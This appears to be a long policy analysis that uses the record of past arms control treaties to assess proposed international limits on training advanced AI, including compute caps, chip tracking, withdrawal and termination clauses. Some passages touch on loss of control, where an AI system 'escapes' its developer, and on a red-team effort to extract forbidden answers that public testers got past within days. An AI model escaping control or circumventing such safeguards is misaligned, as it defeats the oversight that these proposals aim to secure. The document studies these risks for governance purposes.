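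*The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) counted an organisation as major if it had many members, strong institutions or a large staff. About 10 per cent of major organisations had died, compared with 33 per cent of minor ones. One reason is that governments can give a major organisation a new purpose, as they did with NATO after the Cold War. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol moved from ozone-depleting chemicals to HFCs, and the OPCW decided to start identifying the users of chemical weapons just after Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Governments have much less room to repurpose a treaty that only limits the number of warheads.

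Treaties that allow withdrawal can still restrict its timing. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) reviews examples of waiting periods, during which a new member cannot give notice of withdrawal, and notice periods, which delay its departure after it gives notice. The Montreal Protocol uses both. A waiting period protects a young regime while members are still paying the costs of joining. However old the treaty is, a notice period gives the other members time to persuade the departing state to stay or to prepare for its exit.

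Survival is only one measure of a regime, and some features may affect conduct without affecting survival. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of 224 studies of treaties' effects in the journal *PNAS*. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises the review as finding that treaties have often failed to achieve their aims except in trade and finance, and that successful ones work mainly by changing what governments consider normal. The review also found that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties outside those two fields more effective.

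Trade treaties probably do better because members can enforce them by retaliating in kind. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that World Trade Organization members exchange concessions and can bring claims against each other, while disarmament relies more on independent inspection. A country harmed by an illegal tariff can impose a similar one on the offender alone, but if one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention made sarin, the others would gain little by making some too. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem by using trade penalties to protect the ozone layer.

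### Do states only sign what they already intend to do?

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is the selection problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised. If governments mostly promise what they would have done anyway, a treaty may last for reasons unrelated to its design. Governments are also more likely to insist on inspections when they expect strong temptations to cheat, so the treaties with the best verification may also be the hardest to keep.

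A useful feature can look harmful if governments put it mainly in treaties that are hard to keep. Suppose that half of 200 imaginary treaties are easy to keep and half are hard, and that governments put inspections mainly in the hard ones. The treaties with inspections could then fail more often than those without, even if inspections help treaties last.

| Surviving after 50 years | With inspections | Without inspections |
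|---|---|---|
| Easy treaties | 19 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Hard treaties | 48 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| All treaties | 67 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

In a hypothetical group of treaties, inspections raise survival from 90 to 95 per cent among the easy treaties and from 40 to 60 per cent among the hard ones. Inspected treaties still survive less often overall, because inspections are concentrated among the hard ones. Real treaties may well follow this pattern, since the INF Treaty and New START had some of the most intrusive inspections and ended, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none and continues.

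One reply to the objection is that a government's intentions can depend on what its rival does. In the model, each state wants both to hold back, but would build the weapon if it expected the other to. A state may honestly intend to comply, but only because the other side has signed and its compliance can be checked. If the United States and the Soviet Union had each planned to scrap their intermediate-range missiles whatever the other did, they would have had little reason to spend years arguing over inspections.

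Governments' intentions can also change after they sign a treaty. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for 19 years after President Reagan announced his missile defence programme. The treaty probably caused some of that delay, though the technology was also not ready.

These replies show that a treaty can have an effect even if its first members were already willing to comply. However, simply counting which designs lasted still doesn't show whether the design was the reason.

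### Is arms control possible only when nobody needs it?

The strategist Colin Gray wrote that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant", because enemies, who have the most to gain from limits, cannot agree on any that matter, and friends can agree easily but have no need to. Michaela Dodge, who quotes him in the National Institute for Public Policy symposium, notes that many agreements followed the end of the Cold War. She thinks better relations produce arms control, not the reverse. Some of the other speakers had worked on the American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties, so they were partly defending their own decisions.

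The record partly supports Gray. Russia broke the INF Treaty and suspended New START as its relations with the West worsened, and no agreement replaced either. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can solve the technical problems, and that this condition does not seem to be met today.

Many relationships between states are neither clearly hostile nor clearly friendly. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that rivals become more likely to sign when political change makes them less sure about each other. A government that is certain its rival will cheat sees no point in a treaty. If it starts to doubt this, perhaps because the rival has a new leader, an agreement with strict monitoring may become worth the risk, even if it doesn't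 trust that leader.

Vaynman's example is a meeting in a Miami hotel room in September 1987, where President Reagan's advisers argued over how much verification the INF Treaty needed. They did not know whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles at home. The two governments signed the treaty in December, and Vaynman thinks their doubts probably helped them reach agreement.

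This is a good answer to the claim that enemies cannot reach important agreements, but it is less reassuring about how long those agreements last. If a treaty is possible because a state is unsure about its rival, the treaty may be in danger once that state becomes firmly hostile again, as the United States did toward Russia after 2014.

Agreement also does not require both sides to want peace for its own sake. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the ABM Treaty's creators and supporters served disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. That gave people with very different views of the Soviet Union a reason to support the treaty. By 2001 it had lost most of its Republican support.

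Good relations can also weaken the demand for treaties. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how many former advocates of binding arms control turned in the 1990s to voluntary measures and joint projects to secure weapons, which they expected to work faster. Gray would say that they no longer needed treaties, but a treaty signed when relations are good may matter most later, if relations worsen and inspectors are still allowed in. New START gave the United States and Russia some of this benefit between Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the end of inspections in 2020.

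### What the cases can rank

Comparisons within a single treaty are the most useful, because every member has the same text, inspectors and exit clause. Only neighbours of Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty. The military value of mines to a country near Russia can explain this pattern, but the treaty's design cannot. Similarly, the ABM Treaty's rules changed very little between 1974 and 2001, while the American desire for missile defences grew.

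Compliance with the Montreal Protocol seems better for CFCs, which had profitable substitutes, than for HFC-23. The cases therefore best support the explanation that a regime's durability depends on how much more valuable the forbidden technology is than its substitutes. A regime seems especially at risk when that difference changes after states have signed.

Continued agreement among the great powers probably comes next, although it is hard to separate from value. All four treaties that limited rival great powers' main weapons ended. They also had few members, but a larger membership might not have saved them. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists two other abandoned agreements between Russia and the West, the Open Skies Treaty and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, and each had at least 30 members.

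Verification has a clearer effect on whether members comply than on whether a regime lasts. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention exposed Syria's false declaration far sooner than anyone exposed the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, but both conventions survived. Including every capable state seems to matter mainly when a state outside the regime threatens a member. China's missiles weakened the INF Treaty, but most members of the Mine Ban Treaty have not been troubled by China's absence from it.

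These cases don't show whether trade penalties or ease of revision matters more. Only the Montreal Protocol had strong versions of both, and it also had funding and good substitutes for the chemicals it controlled. Trade penalties do have limits, since they did not bring India or Pakistan into the NPT.

Of the features compared, the length of the notice period for withdrawal is the worst at separating regimes that lasted from those that ended. The Washington Naval Treaty had the longest notice period of the nine and ended after about 13 years, while the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention have two of the shortest and have lasted for more than fifty years.

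## How far the record applies to advanced AI

The earlier cases suggest that a ban lasts best when the forbidden technology is worth little more than its substitutes, which is not true of advanced AI. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems. Companies create these systems through training, which involves running enormous calculations on thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a model, a large file of numbers that computers can then use to answer questions or carry out tasks. Using the model in this way is called inference and needs far fewer chips.

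### Comparison with the earlier technologies

| Feature | Advanced AI | Closest earlier case | Prospects for a lasting treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | High for armed forces and the whole economy | Nuclear weapons, but with many more civilian uses | Bad |
| Substitutes | Existing models and specialised systems | Replacements for CFCs | Good for civilian users |
| Capable states | Mainly the United States and China | Soviet-American treaties | Good, but may not last |
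| Inputs | Chips from very few suppliers | CFC production | Good |
| Visibility | Large data centres are visible, software is not | Missile silos and germ laboratories | Mixed |
| Speed of change | Computing needs fall severalfold each year | None | Bad |

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, and that military value usually matters more. Almost every state has renounced chemical weapons, but nuclear-armed states will not give up nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering but are more useful. Many armed forces expect AI to be "game-changing". AI is also more like electricity than a single weapon, so banning all military uses of AI would be like banning industrial technology from warfare in the nineteenth century.

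A treaty could instead forbid only the training of more powerful models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes such a regime, which would let people keep using existing models. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of AI beyond human ability. Hospitals and software firms would then have a substitute for the forbidden product, much as refrigerator makers had substitutes for CFCs. The comparison works less well for armed forces, because an old model may be no defence against an enemy's new one, whereas a refrigerator with a new coolant works regardless of what others use.

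Only a small number of states can build advanced AI, which is more encouraging. Barnett considers the United States and China the main actors, so an agreement between them could form the core of a wider one. But other states may catch up. Lamberth and Scharre note that an open-source equivalent of the language model GPT-3 appeared 14 months after the original. Few governments would turn down a cheap and powerful AI system, whereas most states that could build a nuclear bomb did not want one.

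Chips are the best starting point for a treaty on advanced AI. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would have even fewer companies to watch than there were CFC producers. Members could also refuse to sell chips to non-members, as Montreal Protocol members refused to trade in CFCs with non-members. But the United States already used part of this threat when it began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and both countries are subsidising chip factories at home.

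AI differs most from the earlier technologies in how easily a government could hide and restore what it had promised to destroy. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a few can run it afterwards. The largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A state that claimed to have deleted a dangerous model could be running it again the same day. In this respect AI resembles biological weapons more than chemical ones. Barnett concludes that a treaty should prevent the training, because controlling use would mean monitoring even very small groups of chips.

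### Telling military from civilian uses

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied 24 military technologies and identified two features that affect whether governments can agree to limit them. The first, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. When this is hard, inspectors have to look more closely. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, close inspection also reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty.

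| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Its one agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

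The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union launched satellites with the same rockets from the same sites. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, so the United States stopped asking for inspections. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons, because civilian spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock could also sabotage other satellites. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet side kept asking to include the American space shuttle. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds.

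Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because a military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and because armed forces and companies will use AI for almost everything. Their data support this prediction indirectly at best, since they excluded components such as microprocessors, as well as technologies that only improve other weapons. They say that most of these would also have fallen in the dead zone, but governments also had little reason to limit them.

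The prediction is most convincing for a treaty that permits civilian AI and forbids military AI. A limit on all large training runs would not require inspectors to distinguish between them. The INF Treaty took this approach. It banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, partly because nobody could see from outside which warhead a missile carried. Unlike a ban on military AI alone, a limit on all large training runs would also stop useful civilian projects. The problem of integration would remain, because inspectors would still enter data centres full of commercial and perhaps military secrets.

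### How a cap on computing power loses force

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. By the draft's figures, 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, perform about 10^22 operations in a week, so they would need about 100 weeks to reach the limit.

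Better algorithms produce the same result with fewer operations. If efficiency rises by a factor *g* each year, a fixed cap of *L* operations permits, after *t* years, as much effective training as

*L* × *g*^*t*

would have permitted at the start. At three times a year, this is 3^5, or 243 times as much, after five years. At six times a year it is 6^5, or about 7,800.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective training allowed after five years | Time for 16 H100s to match the original 100-week run |
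|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times as much | 3 weeks |
| 3 times | 243 times | 3 days |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 2 hours |

This can happen without anyone breaking the treaty, just as putting more warheads on each missile did not break the 1972 limit on launchers. The draft sets its limit low to leave a buffer, but with a threefold gain each year, even a tenfold buffer would last only about two years.

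Current estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, efficiency improves about 2.7 times a year, or 141 times in five years. But the study's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the five-year figure could be from about 18 to 10,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about three times a year from the falling price of running models with a given test score, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware and competition. That measures inference efficiency, which may not improve as fast as training efficiency.

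*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no improvement, so a cap on computing power would not weaken. The estimate depends on how much a model improves from added computing power alone, which the study inferred from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Two generations implied yearly gains of four and five times, and the third implied 20.

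MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of about 60 each year. This rate matters if a government wants to copy a forbidden model. But the estimate depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability. Some of the gain may also come from training small models on the answers of larger ones, and under a cap developers would have no new large models to use for this.

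Besides efficiency, changes made to a model after its initial training are a problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can improve a finished model without more training by letting it run longer on each task. They can also adapt it to a new purpose with further training that typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing power.

A cap on the computing power used to train AI can still have a large effect even as efficiency gains weaken it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If this continued while efficiency tripled each year, effective computing power would grow 15-fold a year, or about 760,000-fold in five years. Under a fixed cap, efficiency gains alone would increase it 243-fold over the same period.

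### Would a cap slow the progress that undermines it?

Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a cap on computing power might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives this argument some support. It suggests that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from companies' growing budgets, and that part would stop if a treaty froze the size of their runs.

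Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated from the original papers how much computing power each had taken to develop. About half would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. The researchers who invented the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips.

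These findings are compatible. A small laboratory could have invented the transformer under a strict cap, but would have gained less from it than a company with a huge training budget. Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one contributed, and the papers do not report failed experiments, so a cap might have slowed progress more than his figures suggest. But researchers with fewer chips would also have used them more carefully. The experiments have also grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap may restrict future research more than it would have restricted past research.

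A cap on training would probably slow progress in algorithms without stopping it, and nobody can yet say by how much. Barnett thinks a treaty would not last more than a few months without some restrictions on research (*The Closing Window*). Those restrictions would be much harder to enforce once AI systems can do the research themselves, because the systems would do it through inference, which a cap on training does not limit.

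### Finding hidden chips

Inspectors would have to monitor known data centres, track newly made chips and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for a group concerned with the risk of human extinction, conclude that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become impossible.

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A thousand chips need only the kind of cooling that a hospital or hotel has, and a hundred fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

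Those hundred chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 16 weeks, at the speed given in the draft treaty. A government could therefore break that limit with today's algorithms, in a place that would not be recognisable in satellite images. The treaty would have to rely on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced, or 5 per cent of the total, of which a hundred would be enough to fill the container.

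Intelligence agencies may know about many of the missing chips. If members tracked all new chips, the hidden stock could not grow. The analysis leaves out the hard question of how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

At known sites, the main difficulty is that software is easy to change. As Lamberth and Scharre observe, a government can update a program in the hour after inspectors leave, though it could not build a missile in that time, so monitoring would have to be continuous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several layers of checks, some built into the chips, some outside them (such as taps on network cables) and some that depend on people, including whistleblowers. It also lists many open problems. If governments do not trust these methods, they can switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm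 it, but they would then lose the use of existing models as well.

### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspection

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) offers the most hopeful reading of the nuclear record. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, Soviet-American arms limits and nuclear tests. The failures, such as Iraq's secret programme, happened under weaker, earlier systems. He argues that governments could reduce the main foreseeable difficulties with AI chips to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed, if they had affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and a limited inspection system that they could expand later. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise began with inspections of intermediate-range missiles and added long-range ones later.

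This advice about sequence is useful, but the record behind it is thin. Only a few attempts to cheat under the strongest systems are known, and that count excludes any that went undiscovered. Detecting violations also did not prevent the INF Treaty's collapse. The strong nuclear systems took decades to build, while an AI treaty's rules might need major changes within two or three years.

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues drew similar lessons from five international arrangements, including the IAEA and the OPCW. They consider verification essential. They also recommend a technical staff that can follow new developments, and shared benefits to attract members.

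Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is among those who have suggested the IAEA as a model for AI. Wasil (2024) is more cautious in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, arguing that enforcement depends on the great powers. He cites a change in American policy in Iran's case and Russian obstruction in Syria's. He still wants inspections, but he expects compliance to rise and fall over the decades.

The IAEA's full safeguards restrain only states without nuclear weapons, but an AI treaty would have to restrain the United States and China, so New START is a closer model than the NPT. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections despite deep distrust, but Russia ended the inspections when relations collapsed.

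A treaty with a limited purpose might not need to last as long as the NPT. Wasil wants to delay advanced AI only long enough for research on how to build it safely, and mentions periods of 10, 30 or 50 years. New START lasted long enough to meet the shortest of these, at least formally.

### Is AI too valuable to give up?

Under the model of compliance used for the earlier cases, even quick detection may not deter cheating if advanced AI would give one country a decisive advantage over all others. This is the strongest reason to doubt that we can learn much about AI from the survival of the chemical convention.

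In that model, though, the owner always controls the weapon. Barnett and others who want a treaty fear that developers could lose control of a sufficiently capable system, and that this would harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. Barnett also expects that leaders who feared this enough to restrain their own companies would be willing to enforce the rules against others.

Suppose a government gets 3 from complying. Cheating brings 21 if the system obeys and −50 if it escapes. If the chance of escape is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is

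21(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 21 − 71*p*.

This falls below 3 when *p* is more than about 25 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 40 per cent has no reason to cheat, even if nobody is watching, while one that puts it at 5 per cent is strongly tempted. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that both sides would have to agree the risk is high. A treaty that rested on this fear could also become less stable as scientists learned to control AI systems better, because either government might decide that the forbidden training had become safe enough to try.

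## Duration, revision and exit in proposed AI agreements

A treaty that rests on fear of AI needs a way to adapt when the fear or the technology changes. Two proposals address this in detail, in nearly opposite ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the November 2025 draft by Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI, would last indefinitely. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that governments could extend by two years. Both rely on capping the computing power used in training.

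### The limits and who can change them

The MIRI draft caps new training runs at 10^24 operations. It limits further training of existing models to 10^23, because many people already have copies of models that exceed the 10^24 cap. Any run above 10^22 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Within 120 days, governments must move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. It allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, much as the Montreal Protocol did for asthma inhalers.

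A council made up at first of only the United States and China would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto them. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The council could also amend the treaty for every member. The other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

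The Montreal Protocol, the chemical convention and the IAEA can all tighten at least some of their rules without unanimity. An AI treaty would need this ability more than they did. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the limit of 10^24 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 within five years to stay as strict as it was at the start. That is below the level at which the draft requires any approval. The research ban is meant to slow this decline, but if it worked only partly, Washington and Beijing would have to keep agreeing to lower the limit.

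MIRI's team sees the consensus rule as protection against pressure to weaken the limits, but the rule makes them equally hard to tighten. With only two members on the council, there is no obvious alternative, since neither government would let the other outvote it. Each country that joined later, though, would add another veto.

### Outsiders and violators

Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell other advanced chips, such as those in phones, to those countries. Sales of chip-making machines between members would need American and Chinese consent, to stop a country from joining, building up a chip industry and then leaving.

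This penalty is stronger than those in most earlier regimes, because an outsider would struggle to replace the few companies that dominate the supply. Members would also have their own reason to enforce it, as they did with CFCs, because chips sold to an outsider could be used in a forbidden training run. The penalty depends on Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT.

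The threat is much less effective against China. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips, but added that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions.

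All of these decisions need consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for these vetoes by giving both countries all the technical body's data and placing their inspectors at the larger permitted training runs, so they would probably learn of many violations. But as Iklé pointed out, what a violator gains depends on what happens after detection.

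Under the draft, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise in advance not to treat this as aggression. The council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus.

MIRI's team cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. An attack on a data centre might likewise destroy the chips inspectors know about and end the inspections that could find the rest. Between the United States and China, threatening such an attack would also risk nuclear war. That risk might deter a violation, or neither side might believe the threat.

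### Leaving early

The MIRI draft and Finke's proposal both copy the "extraordinary events" withdrawal clause of the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, while Finke recommends four months for a different purpose.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the largest permitted training run and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members want to be free of the limit before the outsider can overtake them, so their notice period should be no longer than the data centre takes to build. The shortest construction time any company plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed construction of a leading AI facility took about four months, so Finke chooses a four-month notice period.

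Finke's notice period protects the member that leaves, so a longer one would be worse, whereas longer notice is normally better because it protects the members that stay. The calculation also depends on members noticing the construction on the first day. If they noticed after two months, they would still be bound for two months after the outsider's data centre was ready. Finke accepts that the length of the notice period would need to change if construction became faster or if members could monitor outsiders' chips.

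Four months' notice gives little protection against a member that already has its chips and data centres. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about a day. With 100,000, a run a hundred times larger would take about 12 days. A government that had kept its chips could therefore prepare during the notice period and overtake the others within weeks of leaving. Japan similarly used its two years' notice to design the *Yamato*.

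MIRI's draft agreement would require a departing country to give up the means of breakout. During the 12-month withdrawal period, the country must hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit. After it leaves, other countries may still attack it if it starts developing superintelligence. These terms would close the gap that North Korea used when it built up a nuclear industry as a member of the NPT and then left with it. MIRI's team concedes in the draft's commentary that the clause goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

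Such a clause would make the agreement hard to leave, but also hard to join, because an American president would have to accept that leaving meant giving up nearly all of the country's large AI data centres. If the United States left anyway and kept the data centres, nobody could collect the chips without a war.

The draft mentions mechanical alternatives. The United States and China could each install switches that permanently shut down the other's chips, or use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also put important data centres in third countries. These methods would not depend on the departing government's cooperation, but MIRI's team left them out to minimise deterrence.

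Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no one outside it could build advanced AI, partly because of the Washington Naval Treaty's relative success. That treaty is an odd model, since Japan ended it for all five parties just by giving notice. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention have lasted half a century even though members can withdraw on three months' notice, so the record gives little reason to think that removing the clause would help.

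### When the restrictions would end

The treaty text in the MIRI draft contains no test for when the restrictions should end, so the decision would fall to the council. The commentary suggests some tests: a research field with a record of solving AI control problems over years, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong safeguards against misuse, and a single AI project under international monitoring.

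Finke examines this question more closely than anyone else in the debate so far. A relaxation condition is one that, once met, lets the parties raise the limit. A termination condition ends the agreement for good. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- Accuracy: whether the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
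- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- Precedent: whether earlier treaties used something similar successfully.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
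| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Decide on a condition later | Not scored | High | Not scored | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The scores are one researcher's judgement, but the difficulty is real. A fixed date is easy to check but gives governments no information about the danger. The number of AI incidents is less informative than it looks, because new models could be dangerous even if old ones caused no serious harm for years. Anyone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an incident deliberately.

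Measuring progress in safety is difficult too. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded with all ten, but when the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for raising the limit, governments would have raised it and learned within a week that the test was poor.

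Finke therefore recommends starting the restrictions at once and deciding the conditions later. The restrictions would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

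The model for leaving terms to be settled later is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. It worked very well, but it postponed the restrictions, which governments soon wanted because of new evidence of damage. Finke postpones the conditions for lifting restrictions. Those conditions would need consensus, so a government tired of the restrictions could refuse every proposal until the term runs out. The Biological Weapons Convention's working group also needed consensus and never reached it.

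If NATO's members and China joined, all 33 governments would have to accept a proposal. Even if each had a 98 per cent chance of accepting and decided independently, the chance of unanimity would be only about 51 per cent. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide for the rest, which would make agreement easier. In 1995, extending the NPT required only a majority of its parties.

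A fixed term also forces governments to decide an agreement's future on a date set years earlier, when nobody can know whether it will be a good time to negotiate. The United States and Russia were on good enough terms to replace START when it expired, but not New START. Companies would also know the expiry date, and Finke warns that if they expected the agreement to lapse, they could spend its last years preparing to train much larger models the day after.

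### A pause or a standing ban?

People who want to restrict AI disagree about whether the restriction should be temporary. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre's argument that some levels of AI should never be developed, which implies a treaty with no end. MIRI's team wants a halt that lasts until the dangers are resolved, possibly for decades. Others would accept a halt of a few years. These positions overlap in practice, as when Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November 2026 for both an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

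The case for a long halt is that nobody knows how hard it is to make a superintelligent system safe. MIRI's team accepts that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but thinks it might not be enough. Governments could end a long halt early if the problem turned out to be easy, but if a short halt expired too soon, they would have to negotiate again while companies were already training the models the halt was meant to prevent.

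The best argument for a short pause is that AI systems might do much of the safety research themselves. A few years of careful work with existing or slightly better models could then achieve what would take human researchers decades. MIRI's team calls this an irresponsible gamble, arguing that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem and better ones may be too dangerous to use. This disagreement is about how AI research will go, so treaty history cannot settle it.

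The harms of a long halt also grow with time. People would go without whatever medicines, income and knowledge better AI would have brought. Governments would have to monitor data centres and track researchers for decades, and some would misuse those powers. MIRI's team replies that a race to superintelligence is more likely to concentrate power in very few hands. That may be true, but governments tend to find emergency surveillance useful after the emergency has passed.

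The choice between the two proposals depends more on what happens when governments disagree than on the number of years. Finke's plan ends the restrictions unless the parties agree to continue them, while the MIRI draft keeps them in place unless the United States and China agree to lift them. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that researchers solve the safety problem within five years, and that governments then cannot agree on whether they have. The fixed term would end the restrictions too early in 60 per cent of cases, and the standing ban would keep them too long in the other 40 per cent. Anyone who thinks a mistake could kill everybody will prefer to keep the restrictions too long, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will consider that the worse error.

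A standing ban might outlive its purpose, as the 1907 declaration on balloons did. Air forces could ignore that declaration, but an AI ban backed by inspectors and the threat of force would be harder to ignore. Either the United States or China could also keep the ban in place for the wrong reason, for instance because the limits favoured its own companies. A reasonable compromise, which neither proposal includes, would be an indefinite treaty with a scheduled vote, say every five years, in which the restrictions continued unless a large majority wanted to relax them.

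### What governments and companies have agreed so far

Since 29 September 2026, an executive order has required American agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". Recent American announcements that use this term are therefore about AI in general, not the superintelligence that MIRI wants to ban.

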